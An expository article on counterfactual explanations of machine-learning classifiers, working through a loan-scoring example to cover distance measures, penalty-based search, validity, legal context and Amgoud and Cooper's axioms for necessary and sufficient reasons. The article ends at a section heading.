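# Counterfactual Explanations of Classifiers: Domain, Sparsity and Consistency

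## Classifiers, decisions and the question a counterfactual answers

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to a classifier would have had to differ to change the decision, as in "With an income of £44,000 you would have got the loan". A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "reject". Lenders, employers, parole boards and hospitals use classifiers to make decisions about people or to help make them. Machine learning programs produce many of these classifiers by fitting them to past records, and the result can be too intricate for anyone to follow its internal workings. A counterfactual explanation compares the real input with an alternative that the classifier puts in a different class, without describing those workings.

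Most decisions have many such alternatives, and much of the research is about choosing among them. Researchers ask which inputs are allowed as alternatives (the domain), how few features should change (sparsity), and how far an explanation should agree with real data, other models and the explanations that similar people receive (consistency).

### A lender's rule

Take a lender who records three things about each applicant: yearly income, existing debt and years in the present job. Each recorded property is a feature, and the three values together are the input. From them the lender computes a score,

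score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in the job,

with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if the score is 30 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job. The score is 30 − 20 + 6 = 16, which is 14 short of the cut-off, and the lender rejects the application.

The inputs that score exactly 30 form the decision boundary between the two classes. For people with 2 years in the job, it is the straight line where income equals 24 plus twice the debt, and applicants on or above the line are approved. Someone with a debt of 10 therefore needs an income of 44, and every further £1,000 of debt raises the required income by £2,000. An extra year in the job lowers it by £3,000. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees also has a boundary, but it is curved or jagged and lies in a space with too many dimensions to draw. A boundary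 exists only if some input falls on each side. If a lender rejected every possible applicant, there would be no approved input to offer as a counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) rule this out in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* by defining a classifier so that every class has at least one input.

The classes here are decisions, which are easy to confuse with predictions. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) stress the difference in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. A model may estimate the probability that a borrower will default. The lender then combines that estimate with costs and benefits and applies a cut-off, so a fairly risky borrower may still get a loan if the interest rate is high enough. An explanation of a refusal therefore has to cover the whole decision rule, including the cut-off.

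### Why this class rather than that one?

An applicant who asks "Why did you reject me?" rarely wants the full causal history of the decision. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that most writers in these fields take explanation to be contrastive: people explain why one event happened relative to another that did not. The question has the form "Why P rather than Q?" even when Q is unstated. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but a bad answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have explained either action equally well.

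For the loan, the natural foil is approval, but the applicant might instead want to know why the lender rejected this application when a colleague on the same pay got a loan, or when the same lender approved the applicant last year. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "alternative" questions, in which the foil is hypothetical, from "congruent" ones like these, in which both events really happened. A counterfactual explanation in the usual sense answers the alternative question. It describes what would have produced the other decision for the same applicant on the same occasion.

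Lipton thought that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones, because the answer can leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Miller illustrates this with a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why the program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs. Six legs alone do not identify a beetle, so a complete explanation would also have to cover the eyes, wings and sting.

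The loan example shows the same difference in length, with three facts needed to answer "Why reject?" and one to answer "Why not approve?" *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives the definitions now current in the logic-based literature. An answer to "Why reject?" is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the rejection whatever the remaining features may be. For this applicant, that set is the entire record, because changing any one of the three features can raise the score to 30. An answer to "Why not approve?" is a smallest set of features whose values could change the class while the others stay fixed. Any single feature is such a set, since an income of 44, a debt of 3 or 7 years in the job would each have brought approval.

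Lipton also argued that "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to a request for all the causes of P. When a lender can only approve or reject, "Why reject rather than approve?" is a question of this kind, because "approve" just means "not reject". The contrast between the two classes therefore doesn't keep the answer short. Choosing one particular alternative input, such as the same applicant with an income of 44, does. This is a reason to distinguish the foil, which is another outcome, from the counterfactual, which is another input. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) says that people often conflate contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. The two do go together, but an explanation can contrast two outcomes (this treatment rather than that one) without naming any change to the input.

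### What a list of important features leaves open

A more familiar way to explain a classifier is to give each feature a weight for its importance. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, starts with every feature at a default value, such as the average. It then switches the features one by one to the applicant's real values and records how much the score changes at each switch. The change can depend on the order of the switches, so each feature's weight is the average change it causes over all possible orders, known as the Shapley value. With many features there are too many orders to try, so SHAP samples them.

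Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 5 and 4 years in the job, which gives a score of 42. The rejected applicant scores 26 points less. Given the weights, income accounts for 10 points of the gap, debt for 10 and years in the job for 6. This breakdown is correct and informative, but it does not show what would have changed the decision, because the calculation does not use the cut-off. The table shows the applicant's score when some of the features are set to the average, with the decision at the real cut-off of 30 and at two others.

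| Moved to the average | Score | Cut-off 20 | Cut-off 30 | Cut-off 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | reject | reject | reject |
| Income | 26 | approve | reject | reject |
| Debt | 26 | approve | reject | reject |
| Years in the job | 22 | approve | reject | reject |
| Income and debt | 36 | approve | approve | reject |
| Income and years | 32 | approve | approve | reject |
| Debt and years | 32 | approve | approve | reject |
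| All three | 42 | approve | approve | approve |

At a cut-off of 20 any one change is enough, at 30 it takes two, and at 40 all three, yet the weights are 10, 10 and 6 throughout. Nor does it help to compute the weights for the decision instead of the score. The three features then play symmetrical parts, and each gets a third of the responsibility for the rejection at every one of the three cut-offs. (The table only allows moves to the average. If income may go higher, 44 is enough by itself at the real cut-off; which values an explanation may use is a question about the domain.)

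Fernández-Loría and colleagues make both points with examples of their own. In one, three yes-or-no features *a*, *b* and *c* all have the value 1. The score is *a* + *b* + 10*ac* + 10*bc*, which comes to 22, and the decision is positive when the score is 1 or more. The Shapley values are 6 for *a*, 6 for *b* and 10 for *c*, which makes *c* look the most important even though it can never affect the decision. It adds to the score only when *a* or *b* is present, and then the score is already at least 1. Computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score corrects this error by giving *c* a weight of zero, but the weights still don't show which changes would be enough to alter the decision.

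They add that this is not a criticism of SHAP, whose designers meant it to explain scores. SHAP's weights may matter to the applicant if, say, the lender sets the interest rate by the score. For a yes-or-no decision, the weights are the wrong kind of answer, and I see no way to fix them that doesn't end up naming the changes that would have reversed the decision.

### What the inner workings add

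The lender's formula is another kind of explanation, one that describes how the classifier works. Because it has only three weights and a cut-off, anyone who has it can work out every counterfactual by hand. Few classifiers are this simple. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that had 941 weights. Larger networks have millions. Companies also have reasons to keep these details private, including trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the system.

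One common remedy is to use a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. Wachter and colleagues object that such imitations trade off accuracy, ease of understanding and the size of the region in which they hold, and that nobody had worked out how to explain these limits to a lay person. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts outside the classifier, without imitating the classifier. The lender can check it just by running the classifier again with the income set to 44.

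A counterfactual leaves out a great deal. An applicant who learns only that an income of 44 would have been enough cannot tell whether debt counts at all. A different lender, who ignored debt and job and approved everyone with an income of 44 or more, could truthfully give the same explanation. For the law-school network, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for each student's predicted grade to equal the average, allowing race only the two values in the data. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Those for white students left race alone. A white student could not have concluded from this that race was irrelevant, and the paper warns against that inference.

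Researchers disagree about whether such a partial account answers a "why" question. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, hold that a counterfactual does not explicitly answer it, but instead suggests how to get the desired outcome. Fernández-Loría and colleagues regard the inputs whose change reverses a decision as its causes, in a narrow sense that covers only the system's own behaviour. Some of the disagreement is over wording. Amgoud and Cooper treat counterfactuals as answers to "why not" questions, and a person who has been refused a loan may well mean "why not" when asking "why".

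### Where the proposal came from

Wachter and colleagues point out that early rule-based programs gave reasons that convert easily into counterfactuals. For example, a program that recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit would not have recommended it had inflation been lower. For classifiers learned from data, the first worked-out counterfactual explanations came from advertising. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) dealt with firms that wanted to keep their advertisements off objectionable web pages. Managers, customers and developers all needed to know why a classifier had labelled a given page objectionable, and a list of weights was no use with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words or more. Martens and Provost instead offered a minimal set of words whose removal would change the page's class. One set included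 "welcome", which seemed odd until they recalled that adult sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age.

Wachter and colleagues described Martens and Provost's work as the closest to their own in machine learning, but thought it applied only to documents. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, Provost among them, replied that the framework had always been general and extended it to features of any type. Verma and colleagues nonetheless date the proposal of counterfactual explanations to Wachter and colleagues' 2017 paper, which did change the audience. Martens and Provost wrote mainly about organisations that run classifiers. Wachter and colleagues began with the person affected by a decision and set three aims for an explanation: to help that person understand the decision, to provide grounds for contesting it, and to show what could change to get a better result in future under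 the current model.

A single counterfactual may serve one of these aims and fail another. Suppose the applicant has been in the job for 8 years and the lender's record of 2 is a mistake. The true score is 34, and the lender should have approved the loan. "With 7 years in the job you would have been approved" lets the applicant see the error and contest it. "With an income of 44 you would have been approved" is equally true of the classifier, but it would lead the applicant to look for better pay. If the record is correct, advice about the debt may be more useful than either. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals where one would be too narrow.

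They also considered the law, and wrote in 2017 that the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found such a right in the case of a woman whom a telephone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The ruling permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them. In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court required something closer to a list of weights when it ruled that the credit bureau SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, as Rijo (2026) reported in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade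 secret defence at Germany's top civil court*.

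## What counts as a counterfactual explanation

"With an income of £44,000 you would have got the loan" leaves a good deal unsaid, and Wachter and colleagues supplied a template that spells it out. Slightly reworded, the version they published in 2018 runs:

*The classifier returned score p because the variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. If V had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and all other variables had remained constant, it would have returned score p′.*

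*V* contains only the features that change. For the rejected applicant, *V* is income, with an actual value of 30 and an alternative value of 44, while *p* is "reject" and *p*′ is "approve". The 2017 preprint lacked the clause about the other variables, and the clause matters. If the applicant's debt had gone up to 15 along with the income, the score would have been 44 − 30 + 6 = 20, and the lender would still have said no. (Whether debt and job really could stay as they are while someone's income rises by nearly half is a question about the world, which the template leaves aside.)

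The template comes from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if their belief is "sensitive", meaning that they would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues loosened this condition to link a belief to some other fact. They argue that *q* helps explain why *S* believes *p* if *S* would not have believed *p* had *q* been false. In the loan example, *S* is the classifier, *p* is the decision to reject, and *q* is the fact that the applicant earns less than £44,000.

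The idea of nearness also comes from philosophy. On David Lewis's account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the closest possible world to ours in which A holds. A counterfactual explanation reverses the search, because the applicant starts from B, the approval, and wants the nearest A that would have brought it about. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), Lewis admitted that the vague notion of similarity between worlds was the weak spot of his theory. A program that finds counterfactuals needs a numerical measure of similarity instead.

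### The nearest input in another class

Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, state the search as an optimisation problem with constraints. Write *x* for the factual input, *x*′ for a candidate, *h* for the classifier and *P* for the domain of allowed inputs. The task is then to

minimise dist(*x*, *x*′), subject to *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*) and *x*′ ∈ *P*.

The condition *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*), called validity, requires the alternative to change the decision. The distance should also be small, and a counterfactual at a small distance has high proximity. Validity takes priority over proximity. An income of 43 is closer to the applicant's 30 than 44 is, but it gives a score of 29, which does not change the decision, so it is not a counterfactual. An income of 60 is valid but farther away than 44.

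An explanation should not depend on the units in which a feature is recorded, so changes in different features need to be compared on a common scale. The applicant needs 14 more units of income, 7 fewer of debt or 5 more whole years in the job. By the raw numbers, the nearest counterfactual is the one with 7 years in the job. But if the lender recorded time in the job in months, the required change would be 56 instead of 5, and the same counterfactual would be the farthest of the three.

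Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. The MAD is the median of the distances between each person's value and the feature's median. If five applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the median is 40, the distances are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. If the richest applicant earned 600 instead of 60, the MAD would still be 10, but the standard deviation would rise from about 14 to about 226. This resistance to extreme values is one reason they preferred the MAD.

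Let the lender's data give a MAD of 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job. The distance between two applicants is then

*d* = |change in income| / 10 + |change in debt| / 4 + |change in years| / 2.

| Counterfactual | Change | Scale | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 44 | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Debt 3 | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 7 years in the job | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

An income of 44 gives the nearest counterfactual. No combination of changes is nearer, because raising the score by one point requires a change of distance 0.1 in income, 0.125 in debt or about 0.17 in the job.

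In the law-school network, an unscaled distance produced an impossible counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues first added up the squared changes in raw units. College grade averages have a much narrower range than entrance exam scores, so a change that was large for a grade average added little to the distance. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the network predicted a below-average first year. The nearest input with an average prediction had an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, far above anything a student can earn. With the MAD distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9, a combination a student could plausibly have.

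Wachter and colleagues called the MAD distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task. But if more than half of the lender's applicants had no debt, the MAD for debt would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The explanation also depends on who else applies, even when the lender's rule and the applicant's record stay the same. If the other applicants' incomes were more alike, with a MAD of 5, an income of 44 would lie at a distance of 2.8, and the nearest counterfactual would instead be a debt of 3. Karimi and colleagues describe the distances in use as ad hoc formulations with sensible intuitive justifications, and doubt that technical work alone can settle the choice.

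### Searching with a penalty

With a neural network, finding the nearest counterfactual takes a search. Wachter and colleagues convert the requirement to change the decision into a penalty and look for the input *x*′ that makes this sum smallest:

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *f* is the classifier's numerical output, before the cut-off turns it into a decision, and *y*′ is the target output. The first term is the squared prediction error, and λ (lambda) sets how much that error counts against the distance. When λ is small, the sum is lowest for inputs that stay close to the factual input and miss the target. As λ grows, missing the target adds more to the sum.

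Teaching slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) describe the procedure. It starts with a low λ and a random input, and adjusts the input until the sum stops falling. If the output is still further from the target than a chosen tolerance, it raises λ and continues from the input just found. It then repeats the whole search from other random inputs, because the sum can have several local minima and a search that only lowers the sum may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Wachter and colleagues keep the best result and suggest offering the others as additional counterfactuals.

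For the rejected applicant, let *f* be the score and *y*′ the cut-off of 30. Income needs the smallest change to reach the cut-off, so the search changes only income.

| λ | Best income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 | 16 | reject |
| 0.01 | 39 | 25 | reject |
| 0.1 | 43.5 | 29.5 | reject |
| 1 | 43.95 | 29.95 | reject |

The remaining shortfall is 0.05 divided by λ. It shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so the decision never flips. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the search would stop at an income of £43,950, and the lender would wrongly tell the applicant that this was enough for approval. The remedy is to set the target slightly beyond the cut-off and keep raising λ until the decision flips. With a target of 31, a λ of 0.1 gives an income of £44,500 and a score of 30.5, which is enough for approval. In their second experiment, Wachter and colleagues looked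 for changes that would give particular women a diabetes risk score of 0.5. All three of the explanations they printed gave a score of 0.51, so a woman who started above 0.5 would still be above it.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, ran an implementation of such a search on 3,755 decisions from 21 public datasets and checked each result by putting it back through the classifier. The result changed the class for 92% of the decisions when the classifier was a collection of decision trees, and for 89% when it was a small neural network. Their own method, which uses logical reasoning about the classifier's structure, found a valid counterfactual every time. Validity is easy to check, so a lender has little excuse for sending out an invalid explanation.

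### The millionaire and other hard cases

Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "If you had had an income of £1 million, no debt and 40 years in the job, you would have got the loan." This fits the template and is true, since the score would be 1,120. But the lender could send the same sentence to every rejected applicant, and none of them would learn which feature mattered or how close they had come. The problem is that this profile is at a distance of 118.5 from the applicant's, compared with 1.4 for the best answer. Karimi and colleagues reserve the name "counterfactual explanation" for the nearest inputs, so under their definition this profile does not qualify. Others apply the name to any input with the desired outcome and treat nearness as a further virtue, which makes this a valid but useless explanation.

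Language models have given answers much like this when asked to explain their own predictions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models classify every possible input in three small datasets to find the true nearest counterfactual in each case. In one dataset, the models predicted whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million from its area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Asked how a cheaper house would have to differ to pass that price, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the data (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46% of the time. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but on the housing data they overshot the nearest one by an average of 42% of the dataset's span.

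Asking for the smallest possible change produced the opposite failure, with models changing too little to flip their own predictions. On a dataset about people's incomes, the seven models' average share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a later study by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), is more encouraging about model size. Ten models from two older families edited film reviews and pairs of sentences, and each doubling of a model's size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that flipped its prediction. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text. But because it is impossible to list every possible film review, the study could not measure how much larger the edits were than the smallest ones that would have worked.

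Counterfactuals can tie for nearest. If the scale for debt is 5 instead of 4, a debt of 3 is at a distance of 1.4, the same as an income of 44. So is every mixture of the two changes that adds 14 points, such as an income of 37 with a debt of 6.5. There are then infinitely many nearest counterfactuals, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

One response is to report all the tied answers. Ignatiev and colleagues start from the reading on which a counterfactual conditional must hold in all of the closest worlds, and join the answers with "or". They measure distance by the number of features that differ, so ties are very common. For the loan, the full answer is "an income of at least 44, or a debt of at most 3, or at least 7 years in the job". This distance ignores the size of a change, so an income of £1 million with nothing else changed is as near as £44,000. When Ignatiev and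 colleagues tried to list all the nearest answers for the decision-tree classifiers, 428 of the 3,755 decisions ran past a five-minute limit. Each answer here is a small region of inputs, because the trees cut each feature into intervals. For the remaining decisions, the number of nearest answers ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19, which is already more than most applicants would want to read.

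The template also applies when the real decision is favourable. Suppose a lender approves an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and 4 years in the job, who scores 52. At an income of 28 the score would be exactly 30, still an approval, so a rejection needs an income below 28. There is then no nearest counterfactual, because between any income below 28 and 28 itself there is always another. If the lender records income in whole pounds, the nearest counterfactual is £27,999, and the explanation is "With an income of £27,999 you would have been refused". This tells the applicant how far their income could have fallen before the decision changed. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for positive decisions as well as negative ones, though in their abstract they mention only reaching a "desirable outcome". Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application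 Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, adapted the method to accepted loan applications and called the results "positive counterfactuals".

**More than two classes.** Suppose the lender refers scores from 25 up to 30 to a loan officer instead of rejecting them. The nearest input in any other class now has an income of 39, at a distance of 0.9, but it would get the applicant only a referral. Approval still requires an income of 44. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, calls a counterfactual untargeted if it can fall in any other class and targeted if it must fall in a specified one. An untargeted search can return a worse decision than the original. An applicant with a score of 26 is referred, and is just over one point from rejection but four points from approval, so the nearest different decision is a rejection. An explanation for the person affected should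 therefore normally specify the target class. The penalty method requires this anyway, because it needs a value for *y*′.

### The closest world or a close one

In the abstract of their 2017 preprint, Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactual explanations describe the smallest change that would bring a desirable outcome, or arrive at the "closest possible world". In the later abstract, they changed this to a "close possible world". They made the same edit in the body of the paper, where a search that had returned "the closest sample" with a different classification now returned "a close sample". The revision is incomplete, since the later abstract still refers to the smallest change, but it leaves room for several right answers where "closest" suggested only one.

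Requiring the "closest" counterfactual is appealing partly because it is convenient. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) points out that when a decision has many valid counterfactuals, it is unclear which or how many to show, and that researchers commonly avoid this problem by choosing a definition that allows only one answer. Amgoud and Cooper instead define a counterfactual explainer as a function that returns a set of explanations. The loan example supports their approach, because the ranking of income, debt and job came from the spread of other people's records, which has no obvious bearing on what this applicant needs to know.

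The nearest counterfactual also lies on the boundary, where it only just holds. With an income of 44 the applicant scores exactly 30, so a slightly shorter time in the job would have meant a rejection. With an income of 50, at a distance of 2, the lender would have approved the loan however short the applicant's time in the job, as long as the debt stayed at 10. Ignatiev and colleagues find such guarantees systematically by listing both the features to change and the features that must keep their present values. All other features can vary freely. For the decision-tree classifiers, 58% of the features were free on average. For the neural networks the average was 17%, rising to 22% when they moved the counterfactual further from the boundary without changing any more features. An applicant might well prefer a slightly larger change that depends on fewer other features staying the same.

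The nearest counterfactual is not always the relevant one for someone who wants to contest a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model rejects. Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change by the chosen measure. He would also have got the job if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to demand a review based on the second counterfactual, even though it is not the nearest, because the measure of similarity is itself open to dispute. They are surely right, since if nearness decided which facts a person could rely on, an employer could hide evidence of discrimination by changing the measure.

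Offering several counterfactuals helps only if they differ meaningfully. Incomes of £44,000, £44,001 and £44,002 all formally count as counterfactuals, but the second and third add no useful information. *DCFO* (2025), a method for explaining why a program has flagged a data point as an outlier, addresses this by dividing the input space into regions and accepting at most one counterfactual from each. Karimi and colleagues describe other approaches: forbidding later searches from changing features in the same way as earlier ones, requiring each new counterfactual to be a minimum distance from those already found, or rewarding a set of counterfactuals for being spread out. Any sensible method would offer the rejected applicant one counterfactual for each of the three features.

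Whoever runs the classifier still chooses what goes on a longer list, and may prefer to leave out the awkward entries. Listing everything would also be difficult for a lender or employer. Huang and Grote note that a model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of the features that ought not to count, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of those features. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The applicant in the earlier example, whose job record contains a mistake, could then enter the correct figure and see that the model approves the application.

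## Necessary and sufficient reasons: five kinds of counterfactual

A counterfactual can name something the applicant lacked, as in "With an income of £44,000 you would have got the loan." It can also name something the applicant had. For example, a lender with a different rule might say, "If you had not been bankrupt, you would have got the loan." Amgoud and Cooper start from these two forms. "Had it been that *E*, the decision would have been different" gives a sufficient reason, and "had it not been that *E*" gives a necessary one, where *E* is a set of feature values. They divide the two forms into five types of explanation and prove which desirable properties each type can have. Nearly all existing methods produce the type with the weakest guarantees.

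### The five types in a small example

Amgoud and Cooper define a classification theory as a finite set of features, a finite set of at least two possible values for each feature, and a finite set of at least two classes. An explainer is a function that takes a query, consisting of a classifier and an input to explain, and returns a possibly empty collection of explanations. Each explanation is a set of feature values, with at most one value per feature. The loan example fits this definition if the lender records income and debt in whole thousands and time in the job in whole years, each up to some maximum.

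Their own, smaller example is a classifier that uses the temperature and a friend's favourite activity to decide where to take the friend. It has nine possible inputs.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

A *local necessary reason* is a set of the input's values such that changing all of them, in any way, while keeping the rest fixed always changes the class. Suppose the classifier chooses the beach for a climber on a hot day. It would choose the mountain on a mild day and the cinema on a freezing one. Every change of temperature changes the decision, so "hot" is a local necessary reason. "Climbing" is not, because the classifier would still choose the beach if the person were a reader instead of a climber. "Hot and climbing" together also qualify, although climbing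 contributes nothing, because the definition does not require the smallest set.

Adding a value to a necessary reason can also make it no longer necessary. On a mild day with a climber, "mild" and "climbing" are each necessary reasons for choosing the mountain. The pair is not, because changing both could produce a freezing day with a skier, for which the decision is also the mountain. On a freezing day with a reader, the decision is the cinema and has no necessary reason, because it would still be the cinema on a mild day with a reader, a freezing day with a climber, or a mild day with a skier.

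"Hot" is also a *global necessary reason* for the beach, because no input without it is classified as beach. Global necessary reasons consist of values that every input in the class shares, which Amgoud and Cooper call core values. The two mountain inputs share no value, and no value is common to all four cinema inputs, so neither class has a global necessary reason.

Sufficient reasons describe what would have led to a different class. A *global sufficient reason* against a class is a set of values that no input in the class contains. "Hot" is one against the cinema, and so is any complete input from another class, such as "mild and climbing". A *sceptical sufficient reason* is a global sufficient reason that shares no value with the input being explained. A *credulous sufficient reason* is the set of values in which some input from another class differs from the input being explained. For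 the freezing day with a reader, "skiing" is a credulous reason, because a freezing day with a skier leads to the mountain. It isn't a sceptical one, because a mild day with a skier leads to the cinema.

The table lists the reasons of each type for three of the nine inputs. Each pair consists of one value for each of the two features.

| Type of reason | Hot, climbing (beach) | Mild, climbing (mountain) | Freezing, reading (cinema) |
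|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | hot | none | none |
| Local necessary | hot; hot and climbing | mild; climbing | none |
| Global sufficient | mild; freezing; 6 pairs | hot; reading; 7 pairs | hot; 5 pairs |
| Sceptical sufficient | mild; freezing; 4 pairs | hot; reading; 3 pairs | hot; 3 pairs |
| Credulous sufficient | mild; freezing; 4 pairs | hot; freezing; reading; skiing; 3 pairs | hot; skiing; 3 pairs |

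Each input in another class gives exactly one credulous reason, so the totals in the last row are 6, 7 and 5. For a rejected loan applicant, the total is the number of possible records the lender would approve.

All five types are untargeted, meaning that any different outcome will do, so someone who wanted the mountain on that freezing day would learn little from "had it been hot", which leads to the beach. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) address the more specific question "Why P but not Q?" in *Why this and not that?* by computing causes for both outcomes and comparing them.

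### Nine axioms and seven impossible combinations

Amgoud and Cooper began with nine properties that one might want an explainer to have, rather than with these five definitions. They worked out which of those properties an explainer can have at the same time.

| Axiom | What it requires of an explainer |
|---|---|
| Success | Every query gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is the empty set. |
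| Equivalence | Inputs in the same class get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the input has. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that every input in the class has. |
| Sceptical Validity | If another input differs from this one in exactly the values in the explanation, it is in another class. |
| Novelty | An explanation contains no value that the input has. |
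| Strong Validity | No input that contains the explanation is in the original class. |
| Weak Validity | Writing the explanation's values into the input changes its class. |

They then prove five representation theorems, each matching a set of axioms with a type of reason. For example, an explainer satisfies Feasibility and Sceptical Validity if and only if everything it returns is a local necessary reason.

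| Type of reason | Axioms that define it | Does every input have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | no |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | no |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | no |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | yes |

An explainer that never returns an explanation satisfies every axiom except Success, since it has no explanations that could violate the others. All seven combinations of axioms that Amgoud and Cooper prove impossible therefore include Success.

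One of these is Success with Feasibility and Sceptical Validity, as the example of the freezing day with a reader shows. By Success, the explainer returns some explanation for this input. By Feasibility, the explanation contains only values from the input, so it is the empty set, "freezing", "reading" or both. The prediction stays "cinema" if nothing changes, if "freezing" becomes "mild", if "reading" becomes "climbing", or if both change, to "mild" and "skiing". All four candidates therefore violate Sceptical Validity, so no explainer can satisfy all three axioms.

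The other six combinations fail for these reasons:

- Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness: some classes, like the mountain, have no core values.
- Success, Novelty and Strong Validity: suppose there are two yes-or-no features, and the inputs "yes, no" and "no, yes" are in the same class. Any new value for one of these inputs is a value of the other, so no set of new values can rule out the class.
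- Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty: only the empty set is both part of the input and free of the input's values.
- Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity: writing an input's own values into it changes nothing.
- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility: the two mountain inputs share no value, so no part of one can also explain the other.
- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty: two inputs in the same class may use up all the available values between them, which leaves nothing that is new to both.

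Apart from these seven, and from a few axioms that follow from others, every combination is possible.

The results concern explainers that must work for every classifier, and the problems they identify may not arise for a particular one. With yes-or-no features, every input has a local necessary reason, because some input lies in another class and each feature in which the two differ can change in only one way. The old values of these features form a necessary reason, and the new values form a credulous sufficient reason. One kind of reason can exist without the other only when a feature has three or more values.

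### What the usual methods return

The standard search finds an input in another class and reports how it differs from the factual input. Amgoud and Cooper define a credulous sufficient reason as exactly this difference. Methods that look for the nearest counterfactual, the one with the fewest changes, or any counterfactual within a fixed distance all return this type of reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity if and only if it ranks all sets of feature values, places every credulous reason above all other sets, and returns whatever ranks highest. The methods differ only in how they rank the credulous reasons.

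"With an income of £44,000 you would have got the loan" is one of these reasons. It is guaranteed only if the applicant's other features stay the same, so it might not hold for a friend with that income, or even for the applicant after borrowing more.

An income of 50 with a debt of 10 gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes the time in the job irrelevant. This pair is a global sufficient reason against rejection, as are the guarantees that Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva compute. It is not a sceptical reason, because all the values in a sceptical reason must be new and the applicant already has a debt of 10. An income of 30 with no debt would also guarantee approval whatever the time in the job, since the score would be at least 30, but it isn't a sceptical reason either, because the applicant's income is already 30. An income of 31 with no debt is a sceptical reason. The version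 with an income of 30 requires less of the applicant and is surely the better explanation, so the demand for entirely new values seems misplaced when the aim is a guarantee.

Global sufficient reasons always exist, but that also means little. The proof uses a complete input from another class, which in the loan example could be the millionaire's record. An explainer that gave this record to every rejected applicant could satisfy Success, Equivalence and Strong Validity and still be useless.

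### Do necessary reasons suit people better?

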